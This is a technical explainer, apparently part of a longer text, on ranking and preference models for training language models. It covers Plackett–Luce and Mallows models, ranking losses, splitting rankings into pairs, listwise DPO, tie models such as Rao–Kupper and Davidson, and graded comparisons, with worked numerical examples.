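With two options, the Plackett–Luce model is the Bradley–Terry model. The two models also give the same probabilities for pairs inside a longer ranking. Three of the six possible rankings here put A above B, and their probabilities add up to 0.731, which matches the Bradley–Terry probability. Both models also use the same noise, since adding an independent Gumbel error to each score and sorting the results produces a Plackett–Luce ranking. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) recommends this as an efficient way to sample one.

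Luce's axiom fails when options are near-copies of each other. Suppose the judge also sees A′, which is answer A with a few words changed. B won 27% of the time against A alone, and it should do about as well against A and A′ together, since they are effectively one rival, but Plackett–Luce lowers B's chance of coming first to 16%. This is a concern for language models, which often give several similar responses to one prompt. A mixture of several Plackett–Luce models, one for each group of judges, relaxes the axiom.

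The probability of a ranking also depends on the order in which the judge chooses. If the judge removes the worst answer first, with odds based on the same scores, the ranking A, C, B has a probability of 0.216 instead of 0.179. The model therefore assumes that people pick the best answer first, but few datasets record how people ranked.

Many rankings are incomplete, and Turner and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In a subset ranking, the judge orders only some of the options and says nothing about the rest, so the denominators contain only the options in that ranking. In a top-k list, the judge picks the best k in order and implicitly places everything else below them. The product then stops after k factors, but the unranked options stay in every denominator. The report "A is best" therefore has a probability of 0.665 if the judge saw all three answers and 0.731 if the judge saw only A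 and B, so a dataset has to record which options the judge saw. The 0.665 is also the sum of the probabilities of the two full rankings that start with A. Plackett–Luce gives this sum in one step, but for most partial orders the sum over linear extensions is much harder to compute.

Software for partial rankings often handles either subset rankings or top-k lists, but not both. In the comparison by Turner and colleagues, the packages PlackettLuce and choix accepted subset rankings, while PLMIX, ROlogit and mixedMem accepted top-k lists. Entering a top-k list as a subset ranking discards the information that the ranked options were preferred to the unranked ones.

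### Mallows models

A Mallows model has no scores. It starts from a central ranking π₀ and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it:

$$P(\pi) = \frac{\varphi^{\,d(\pi,\pi_0)}}{\sum_{\pi'} \varphi^{\,d(\pi',\pi_0)}}, \qquad 0 < \varphi < 1.$$

The distance d is often the Kendall distance, the number of item pairs that the two rankings order differently. When φ is small, judges' rankings stay close to the central ranking. The table compares a Mallows model with φ = 0.368 and central ranking A, B, C to the Plackett–Luce model with scores 2, 1 and 0.

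| Ranking | Kendall distance | Plackett–Luce | Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.216 | 0.179 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.029 | 0.066 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

The models differ only when B comes first. Under Plackett–Luce, A is then the likely runner-up because its score is 2 higher than C's. Under the Mallows model, a ranking's probability depends only on how many pairs it reverses.

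With the Kendall distance, any two neighbours in the central ranking swap with the same probability, here 0.269. This suits ordinal data in that the model doesn't need to estimate the size of any gap, but it can't represent the plausible case where judges split over A and B and nearly all reject the bleach. Fitting is also difficult, because ten options have 3,628,800 possible central rankings, and finding the one closest to a set of observed rankings is NP-hard under the Kendall distance. A fixed central ranking also doesn't include answers that nobody has ranked.

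*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) adapts the idea to language models with a different distance, the reverse major index, which gives simple formulas for best-of-several choices and top-k lists. It uses the model's log-ratios, the scores in DPO, as a proxy for positions in the central ranking.

### Kendall's τ and NDCG

Before choosing a loss it helps to decide what makes one predicted ranking better than another. Kendall's τ, the correctly ordered pairs minus the misordered ones as a share of all pairs, counts every pair equally. Search engines more often use normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which needs a relevance grade g for each result. A result's gain is usually 2^g − 1, and the measure divides it by a discount that grows with the position i:

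$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{2^{g_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}.$$

Suppose judges grade four search results P, Q, R and S as 3, 2, 1 and 0, which gives gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0. One search engine puts P first but reverses the other three. Another swaps P and Q but ranks R and S correctly.

| Measure | P, S, R, Q | Q, P, R, S |
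|---|---|---|
| Misordered pairs | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Kendall's τ | 0 | 0.67 |
| NDCG with gain 2^g − 1 | 0.936 | 0.843 |
| NDCG with gain g | 0.916 | 0.922 |

The second ranking is clearly better by τ, but the first is clearly better by the usual NDCG. Someone who reads only the top result would also prefer the first.

The last row uses the grade itself as the gain, another common choice. With this gain, the other ranking scores higher, even though the grades and both rankings are unchanged. NDCG therefore treats grades as quantities and isn't purely ordinal, so which ranking scores higher can depend on a formula that didn't come from the judges.

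### Four ranking losses

Neither measure can be used directly as a training loss. Burges, Ragno and Le explained why in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (2006). The measures depend on the scores only through the sorted order, so a small change in a score usually leaves them unchanged, but they jump when two items swap places. The derivative is therefore either zero or undefined. Search researchers developed four widely used substitutes between 2005 and 2008. The amounts of computation given below are for a list of n items and exclude computing the n scores, which all four require.

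| Loss | Input | What training minimizes | Cost per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankNet (2005) | Ordered pairs | Logistic loss, summed over pairs | Up to n(n − 1)/2 terms |
| LambdaRank (2006) | Graded items | The same, with each pair weighted by its effect on NDCG | The same, plus a sort |
| ListNet (2007) | A number for each item | Cross-entropy between two distributions over items | n terms |
| ListMLE (2008) | A full ranking | Negative log-likelihood under Plackett–Luce | n − 1 terms |

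RankNet sums the Bradley–Terry loss from the previous section over every ordered pair in a list. According to *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020), its main weakness for search is that it treats every inversion as equally harmful.

LambdaRank multiplies each pair's gradient by |ΔNDCG|, which is how much NDCG would change if the two items swapped places in the current ranking. When the four search results are in the right order, the weight is 0.157 for P and Q and 0.007 for R and S, so the top pair counts about 21 times as much. The program sorts the list again after each update because the weights depend on current positions. Any other ranking measure can replace NDCG. Burges (2010) reports in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* that an ensemble of LambdaMART models, the decision-tree version of LambdaRank, won a track of that year's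 Yahoo! ranking challenge.

ListNet compares two probability distributions. One comes from the labels ℓ and the other from the model's scores, both through the formula for Plackett–Luce's first choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ListNet}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \log p_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

In principle the two distributions could range over all n! rankings, but *L2R2* (2020) notes that ListNet uses only the first position because the full set is so large. The labels have to be numbers, so an analyst who has only a ranking must invent their spacing. That spacing changes the target. For the carpet answers, labels of 2, 1 and 0 give a target of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, while labels of 4, 2 and 0 give 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

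ListMLE needs no such numbers. Its loss is the negative log of the Plackett–Luce likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ListMLE}} = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \Bigl[\log\bigl(e^{s_k} + \dots + e^{s_n}\bigr) - s_k\Bigr].$$

A program can build the sums from the bottom of the list upwards, adding one term at a time, so the computation grows only in proportion to n. For a thousand documents, there are 999 terms, compared with RankNet's 499,500. For five responses from a language model, the difference is trivial next to the computing time needed for the scores.

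Suppose each of the two search engines gives its results scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the order it lists them. The ListMLE loss is 4.16 for the ranking P, S, R, Q and 1.92 for Q, P, R, S. The second ranking is also better by RankNet's loss and Kendall's τ. ListNet's loss, with the grades as labels, is nearly equal for the two, at 1.357 and 1.355. So a loss computed over the whole list doesn't necessarily put more emphasis on the top of it.

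### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Many developers avoid listwise losses by splitting each ranking into pairs, which is called rank breaking. A full ranking of five options gives ten pairs. A top-k list gives fewer. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) counts each listed option as beating everything below it, so the top two of five give seven pairs. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human rankings, used all the pairs from each full ranking.

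Pairs from the same ranking aren't independent. If a judge ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so the third pair adds no information. Treating all three as separate judgments overstates the evidence.

Treating the pairs in a ranking as independent does surprisingly little harm to the estimated scores. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assumed Plackett–Luce rankings and a reward that is linear in known features. They proved that fitting the full rankings and fitting all the pairs both converge to the true reward, and that the full-ranking fit has the smaller variance in large samples. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) explains that fitting the pairs still works because each pair, taken alone, has the right Bradley–Terry probability,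 even though the fit ignores how the pairs depend on each other.

When the options are equally good and each has its own score, we can calculate exactly how many more rankings the pairwise fit needs to match the accuracy of the full likelihood. It needs about 4% more when each ranking has three options, 9% more with five and 15% more with ten, and never more than a third more. A bigger problem is that treating the pairs as independent makes the standard errors 29% too small with five options and 48% too small with ten.

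Keeping only some of the pairs introduces bias. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) studies pairs taken from Plackett–Luce rankings by a process that depends on rank position. The table applies this to the carpet answers, with true scores of 2, 1 and 0 and unlimited rankings.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
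| All three | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 2, 1, 0 |
| First place against each of the others | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 2, 1, 0 |
| First against second only | 0.693 | 0.546 | 0.731 | 1, 0.19, 0 |
| First against last only | 0.860 | 0.766 | 0.953 | 3, 1.19, 0 |

C seldom ranks in the top two, and when it does, noise has usually favoured it, so pairs taken from the top two places make it look better than it is. Keeping only the first and last places instead exaggerates the gaps between items. In both cases the distorted frequencies fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so no test of fit would reveal the problem.

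If rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, the choice of which pairs to keep may depend on the winner's position but not on the loser's. When the judge picks one of two remaining options, the odds between them are those the model gives, regardless of earlier picks. Selecting pairs by the loser's position makes the selection depend on later picks, which can distort those odds. If the rankings don't follow Plackett–Luce, fitting pairs and fitting whole rankings can converge to different scores, even when every pair is included.

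Tang and Feng point out that language-model researchers often keep only the best and worst responses in each ranking. When people produce the rankings, this is likely to make the reward gaps too wide, because people are inconsistent.

### Whole rankings in language-model training

A reward model can use the Plackett–Luce loss directly. The early Starling models did so, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). DPO extends just as easily. With the log-ratio h_θ as before, replace each score in the ListMLE loss by βh_θ(x, y_k):

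$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{\beta h_\theta(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\beta h_\theta(x,y_j)}}\right].$$

Z(x) cancels here too, and for two responses this is exactly the DPO loss, as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) shows.

Other methods use ranking techniques from search. LiPO weights pairs in the style of LambdaRank, according to *Follow the Winners* (2026), and *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) uses similar weights to train a model across several languages. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) replaces NDCG with a differentiable approximation.

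The efficiency figures above suggest that keeping rankings whole should help only a little, and the cleanest comparison supports this. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with an existing reward model. They kept only prompts on which neighbouring responses had clearly different scores, which left 1,675 for training and 369 for testing. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with DPO on all ten pairs or with PL-DPO on the whole ranking, using the same number of training steps and five random seeds. The table shows Spearman's correlation between the test responses' target positions and those predicted from each model's probabilities (1 is perfect and 0 means no relation).

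| Training | 0.5B parameters | 1.5B parameters | 7B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on all pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| PL-DPO | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |

PL-DPO beats DPO in every comparison, but by at most 0.014, and at 1.5 billion parameters the lead is about the size of the standard error. The paper's own method, f-RPO, gains much more. It also trains on whole rankings, but it gives extra weight to pairs far apart in the ranking and replaces the log-likelihood with a different function of the scores. The choice of loss therefore mattered more than whether the ranking was kept whole. The paper does not compare DPO and PL-DPO in the same way on the quality of the text they generate.

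Tang and Feng sampled five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained models on the ranked responses in several ways. GPT-4.1-mini then compared the trained models' answers with fixed reference answers on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval's length-controlled score adjusts for the tendency of such judges to favor longer answers.

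| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 1.5 |
| DPO, all pairs from the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 11.5 |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 3.5 |
| Mallows, best against worst | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 1.5 |
| Mallows, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 3.5 |

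This result is weaker evidence for ranked data than it first appears. Plackett–Luce's lead of more than 7 points over ordinary DPO turns into a small deficit once the benchmark controls for length, so longer answers probably explain much of it. The Mallows loss also beats DPO by 8.5 points on raw win rate when both use the same single pair, which again suggests that the gain comes from the loss rather than the ranked data. The advantage disappeared when Tang and Feng repeated the Arena-Hard test with GPT-5-mini as the judge. DPO won 25.9%, Plackett–Luce 24.9% and Mallows with the top two 25.8%.

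The poor result for DPO on all pairs doesn't match the study by Haldar and colleagues, in which this method did nearly as well as PL-DPO. One likely reason is the amount of training. Tang and Feng's version took almost eight times as long as DPO on one pair, whereas Haldar and colleagues held the number of steps fixed. Repeated updates on overlapping pairs from the same prompts could easily cause overfitting.

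Ranking more of the responses didn't help much either. Under the Mallows loss, going from the top two of five responses to a complete ranking lowered the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 53.0% to 51.1% and left Arena-Hard about the same. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker responses is harder to judge and so adds noise.

*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) reports larger gains over DPO, between 2.5 and 4.8 points of average benchmark accuracy on three models. However, its training target is a distribution over all the responses that mixes several dimensions of quality, so the model receives more information than a ranking alone would provide.

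Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, ran another direct test in robotics. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task, in groups of three, four or five. They trained reward models on the rankings with either the Plackett–Luce loss or the Bradley–Terry loss on all the implied pairs, and then trained the robot on those rewards. Over three tasks and three group sizes, Plackett–Luce had the higher success rate in three of the nine comparisons. Even its best result, 26% against 7% at pressing a button with groups of five, wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.405). With five runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

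AI models produced all the rankings in the studies by Haldar, Tang and Katkuri and their colleagues. A reward model that scores each response separately can't produce the inconsistent orders that Plackett–Luce and Mallows models were designed to describe, so the results may not carry over to rankings by people.

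## Handling ties

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A add up to 1. This leaves no probability for a tie, even though judges often declare one. Researchers either convert ties into data the model can fit or extend the model with a third outcome.

### Dropping or splitting ties

Suppose 100 judges compare answers A and B. Fifty prefer A, 20 prefer B, and 30 call it a tie. The score gap that Bradley–Terry fits depends on how the analyst handles the ties.

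| Treatment of the ties | Wins for A and B | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 50 and 20 | 0.92 |
| Count half a win for each side | 65 and 35 | 0.62 |
| Pick a winner at random | 65 and 35 on average | about 0.62 |
| Count a full win for each side | 80 and 50 | 0.47 |

A ranks above B in every case, but the largest gap is almost twice the smallest. Assigning each tie a random winner gives about the same gap as half-wins but adds noise, so the analyst in this example would need about 50% more comparisons to reach the same precision. Half-wins are therefore the better choice if the software allows them. None of the four treatments can be used to predict how often future comparisons will be ties, which is why *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) recommends modelling draws explicitly.

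How ties are handled also matters in real data. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* measured how far win rates in Chatbot Arena were from 50%. For a pair of models at the 10th percentile, counting ties as half-wins instead of dropping them reduced this distance from 13.3 to 10.5 points. Reliably detecting the difference between the models then required 300 judgments instead of 186.

### The Rao–Kupper model

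*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two standard extensions of Bradley–Terry that allow ties. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published the first in 1967, reasoning that a judge may be unable to detect a small difference.

Let d = s_A − s_B be the score gap. As in Bradley–Terry, the judge perceives d plus logistic noise. The judge now names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than a threshold α, and otherwise declares a tie. A therefore wins when d plus the noise exceeds α, and B wins when it falls below −α. With ν = e^α,

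$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d-\alpha) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+\nu e^{s_B}}, \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-d-\alpha) = \frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_B}+\nu e^{s_A}}.$$

The rest of the probability belongs to the tie:

$$P(A \sim B) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,e^{s_A}e^{s_B}}{(e^{s_A}+\nu e^{s_B})(e^{s_B}+\nu e^{s_A})}.$$

If ν = 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equally good options tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), which is one half when ν = 3. The model fits the 100 judges above exactly when ν = 2 and the gap is 0.69.

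The threshold makes most sense when judges are trying to perceive a real quantity. For example, *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties* (2024) applies the model to judges who compared rates of honour-based abuse in different wards and sometimes couldn't tell two wards apart. With more thresholds, the same approach handles graded answers such as "slightly better".

### The Davidson model

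Luce's choice axiom requires the odds of A beating B to be e^d. The Rao–Kupper model breaks this rule. With ν = 3 and a gap of 1, A wins 4.35 times as often as B, while e^1 is only 2.72. In 1970 Roger Davidson proposed a model that keeps the axiom and adds one assumption, that the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

$$\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = e^{d}, \qquad P(A \sim B) = 2\nu\sqrt{P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ A)}.$$

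Let q be the probability that B wins. Then A wins with probability e^d q, and they tie with probability 2νe^(d/2) q. These must add up to 1, which determines q and gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+2\nu\, e^{(s_A+s_B)/2}}, \qquad P(A \sim B) = \frac{2\nu\, e^{(s_A+s_B)/2}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+2\nu\, e^{(s_A+s_B)/2}}.$$

The formula for B's win has e^(s_B) in the numerator. Setting ν = 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model, and when ν = 1, options with equal scores tie half the time. Some sources, including *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), use ν for the quantity written as 2ν here, so published values of ν aren't always comparable.

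The next table sets both models so that equal options tie half the time.

| Gap | Rao–Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.475, 0.415, 0.109 | 0.388, 0.470, 0.142 |
| 2 | 0.711, 0.246, 0.043 | 0.534, 0.393, 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.948, 0.046, 0.006 | 0.776, 0.210, 0.014 |

The probability of a tie appears to fall much more slowly with the gap in Davidson's model than in Rao–Kupper, mostly because the two models use different scales. A Davidson gap of 1.54 gives win, tie and loss probabilities of 0.467, 0.433 and 0.100, which are close to those of Rao–Kupper at a gap of 1. It would take a lot of data to tell the two models apart.

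The simple treatments of ties have different effects under the Davidson and Rao–Kupper models. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) shows that Davidson's model is equivalent to a two-stage process. The first stage determines whether there is a tie, and if there isn't, the second picks the winner by an ordinary Bradley–Terry comparison. Dropping ties therefore leaves the fitted gap unbiased if Davidson's model is right. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) derives the bias that results from breaking ties at random when the Rao–Kupper model is right. This table shows the gap that Bradley–Terry would fit, given unlimited data and a true gap of 1.

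| True model | Ties dropped | Ties split or broken at random |
|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Splitting ties makes the gap too small under both models. Dropping them does not distort the gap under Davidson's model but exaggerates it under the other. Dropping ties still loses some information under Davidson's model, because ties are less likely when the options are far apart, so a tie is evidence that the gap is small. If ν is known to be 1, the loss is zero for equal options, 11% of the information about the gap when the gap is 1, and 35% when it is 2.

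However, a model built for ties doesn't always fit better. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared three of the simple treatments with Davidson's model, which did unexpectedly poorly.

### How a tie moves the scores

The negative log-likelihood of a tie has a simple derivative with respect to the gap:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{tie}}}{\partial d} = c\,\bigl[P(A \succ B) - P(B \succ A)\bigr],$$

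where c is 1 for Rao–Kupper and ½ for Davidson. The same formula with c = ½ also holds for Bradley–Terry with half-wins. If A is ahead, the derivative is positive, so a gradient step lowers A's score and raises B's. If the scores are already equal, the tie has no effect.

This table shows how far each score moves per unit of step size. A win for A pushes the scores apart, and a tie pulls them together.

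| A's lead | Bradley–Terry, half-wins: win, tie | Rao–Kupper, ν = 3: win, tie | Davidson, ν = 1: win, tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0 | 0.75, 0 | 0.50, 0 |
| 1 | 0.27, 0.23 | 0.52, 0.37 | 0.38, 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.45 | 0.13, 0.85 | 0.18, 0.32 |

Rao–Kupper moves the scores of tied items together most strongly. It also moves scores apart more strongly than Bradley–Terry after a win, because the winner has to lead by more than the threshold.

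### Ties in direct preference optimization

Developers who use DPO usually avoid ties. Chen and colleagues note that the Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar responses, and that the Qwen2 team paired only the best and worst of several samples. To test whether ties could be useful, Chen and colleagues put the Rao–Kupper and Davidson probabilities into the DPO loss. The gap d becomes β times the difference between the two log-ratios, as in ordinary DPO, and each pair has a win or tie label. The Rao–Kupper version, DPO-RK, uses ν = 3, and the Davidson version, DPO-D, uses ν = 1.

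In DPO, two responses have equal scores when the trained model keeps the ratio between their probabilities the same as in the reference model. If the reference model gives A and B probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, a tie pulls the trained model towards that ratio of 2 to 5, not towards equal probabilities. Training on ties should therefore keep the model closer to the reference.

Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarization. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 for French to English. For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a model with DPO on all the human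 comparisons. For each post, they then relabelled the pair with the smallest score gap as a tie, which produced about 14,000 ties.

The table shows each method's best BLEURT score on Chinese, excluding one run whose translations were about three times too long. For summaries, it shows the share that an automatic judge preferred to human-written ones, with β = 0.3. A lower KL divergence means the model stayed closer to the reference.

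| Training | Chinese BLEURT | KL | Summary win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 63.7% | 10.0 |
| DPO, ties labelled as wins | 66.6 | 18.2 | 58.6% | 4.5 |
| DPO-RK, with ties | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| DPO-D, with ties | 67.1 | 13.3 | 68.8% | 22.5 |

Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO reduced performance, which supports the usual practice of dropping them. DPO-RK and DPO-D avoided this decline. On Chinese, they matched DPO's best score with less than half the KL divergence. The lower divergence is useful because large divergences often came with bad output. For instance, the run with the overlong translations had a KL of 174 and the highest BLEURT score.

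The other results are weaker. On French, the best BLEURT scores were within 0.2 points of each other, and DPO-RK's best score on a second metric, COMET, was slightly lower than DPO's. The summary win rates come from 256 test posts, so each has a standard error of about 3 points. With the best β for each method, DPO on clear pairs and DPO-D both reached 71.5%, at similar KL. Every DPO-RK and DPO-D run included the ties, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the ties from that of the new loss for wins.

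The clearest benefit was in recognizing ties. On held-out Chinese translations with β = 0.1, DPO trained only on clear pairs correctly identified 87.1% of clear pairs but only 33.1% of tied ones. It often overwhelmingly favored one of two translations with nearly identical scores. DPO-RK correctly identified 74.5% of clear pairs and 71.7% of tied ones. For a neural network, dropping ties can do more than slightly reduce precision, because the remaining data has no examples of pairs that should have similar scores.

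These ties came from BLEURT or from a model's own score gaps rather than from people, and Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation. Later work has a similar problem. Language models labelled the ties in an experiment by Liu and colleagues, and a stress test in *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses pairs of responses with equal scores. *TODO* proposes another tie-aware version of DPO and reports that it predicts preferences more accurately than the original DPO.

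### Making ties to remove a bias

An artificial tie can help correct a bias in a reward model. If the model has learned to favour long answers, a developer could pad an answer to a full page without improving it and label the two versions a tie. The padded version starts with the higher score, so training on the tie pulls the two scores together, most easily by reducing the weight given to length.

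In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study how to choose such pairs. They use ordinary DPO and pick the winner of each tie at random, which on average has the same effect on training as half-wins. Since a tie has no effect when the scores are already equal, they keep the pairs with the largest score gaps. In their tests, this reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as randomly chosen ties did, but with fewer pairs. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that randomly labelled ties only shrink a bias that training on the clear pairs continues to produce. Its method labels every tie against the bias, with a weight that cancels it at the start of training.

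### Ties that people declare

The large studies of human-declared ties concern leaderboards rather than training. Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 models to 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 chatbots, of which 20.4% were ties. The standard Rao–Kupper and Davidson models had errors of more than 10% on the ties, because a single tie parameter ν couldn't describe every pair of chatbots. Letting ν vary between pairs cut the error by two orders of magnitude, but this is less impressive because the featured version has 2,580 tie parameters for 3,455 pairs. The top of the ranking barely changed between models, so a simple treatment of ties is enough for a leaderboard meant only to identify the best chatbots.

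*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a tie is evidence that two chatbots are equally good. The study replayed about 160,000 votes from three arenas in order, predicting each result before updating the ratings. Skipping the update after each tie made the predictions 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though the results to be predicted still included ties. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference. Ties were about 37% more likely on questions that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy, but their frequency depended little on how close the two ratings were. This conflicts with *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, which found that nearly even chatbots tied more often, with a correlation of −0.58 between tie rate and winning margin. That analysis left out pairs with few decisive votes,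 which may explain part of the disagreement.

This objection applies less to reward models because they score answers, not chatbots. If two chatbots both correctly name the capital of France, the tie is poor evidence about which chatbot is better but good evidence that the two answers deserve similar scores. A reward model can therefore use the tie without adjustment.

A bigger concern is that a recorded tie may really be an incomparable pair. All the methods above would then pull the two scores together as if the answers were equally good. Turner and colleagues note that in longer rankings, a tie can also mean that one option is better but the measurement was too coarse to show it.

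## Using answers that say how much better

In many datasets, judges grade how much better one response is than another. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used six grades, from the first response being much better to the second being much better. The Bradley–Terry loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" as the same win. Statisticians usually keep the distinction with ordinal regression, which estimates how large a difference each grade represents. Language-model developers have more often assigned each grade a number by hand.

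### Cutting the score gap into grades

Ordinal regression assumes that each answer reflects a hidden number, and that ordered thresholds divide the number line into categories. For comparisons, the hidden number is the score gap d plus random noise, as in the Rao–Kupper model, and the judge reports the grade whose interval contains it. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) credits Alan Agresti with adapting this model to graded comparisons in 1992.

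Number the grades from 1 (worst for A) to H (best for A), with thresholds ζ₁ < … < ζ_{H−1}. If the noise is logistic, this is the ordered-logit model:

$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - d), \qquad P(\text{grade} = k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - d) - \sigma(\zeta_{k-1} - d),$$

where ζ₀ = −∞ and ζ_H = ∞. The loss is the negative log of the second expression. With three grades and thresholds at −α and α, the top grade has probability σ(d − α), so this is the Rao–Kupper model. With two grades and a threshold of zero it is Bradley–Terry. Davidson's model is the three-grade case of a different family, in which the log-odds between neighbouring grades rise in proportion to d.

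The table uses thresholds of ±0.5 and ±2. The carpet answers A and B have a gap of 1, and A and C have a gap of 2.

| Gap | Much worse | Slightly worse | About equal | Slightly better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.258 | 0.245 | 0.258 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.135 | 0.195 | 0.354 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.058 | 0.107 | 0.318 | 0.500 |

The gradient has a simple form:

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial d} = P(\text{a lower grade}) - P(\text{a higher grade}).$$

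At a gap of 1, the report "A is much better" widens the gap by moving each score 0.73 per unit of step size, while "A is slightly better" moves each by only 0.11. At a gap of 2, "slightly better" narrows the gap, with a step of 0.32, because a mild preference is evidence that the winner is ahead but not far ahead. This is the main practical difference from Bradley–Terry, where every win widens the gap.

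Han, Tang and Xu (2024), in *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models*, derive the large-sample variance of the fitted scores for a family that includes all these models. By their formula, with the five grades above and known thresholds, one graded answer gives as much information as 1.26 forced choices when the two options are equal, 1.57 when their scores differ by 1, and 2.67 when they differ by 2. Infinitely many grades would raise these figures only to 1.33, 1.70 and 3.17, so there is little reason to offer judges a very fine scale.

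The all-threshold loss is an alternative that doesn't assign probabilities to the grades. It turns each threshold into a yes-or-no question (is the gap above this threshold?) and adds up the logistic losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} = \sum_{\zeta_l \text{ below the grade}} -\log\sigma(d-\zeta_l) \; + \sum_{\zeta_l \text{ above the grade}} -\log\sigma(\zeta_l-d).$$

At a gap of 1, the answer "A is slightly better" has a loss of 1.04 under both the ordered-logit and all-threshold losses. For "A is much worse", the ordered-logit loss is 3.05 and the all-threshold loss is 6.04. The all-threshold loss is larger because it adds a penalty for each of the three thresholds that the gap is on the wrong side of.

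### Assigning the numbers by hand

Three other losses use the grades without estimating thresholds. In these losses, d is the winner's lead, and the numbers are ordered from the strongest grade to the weakest.

| Method | Loss | Typical numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled | −m log σ(d) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
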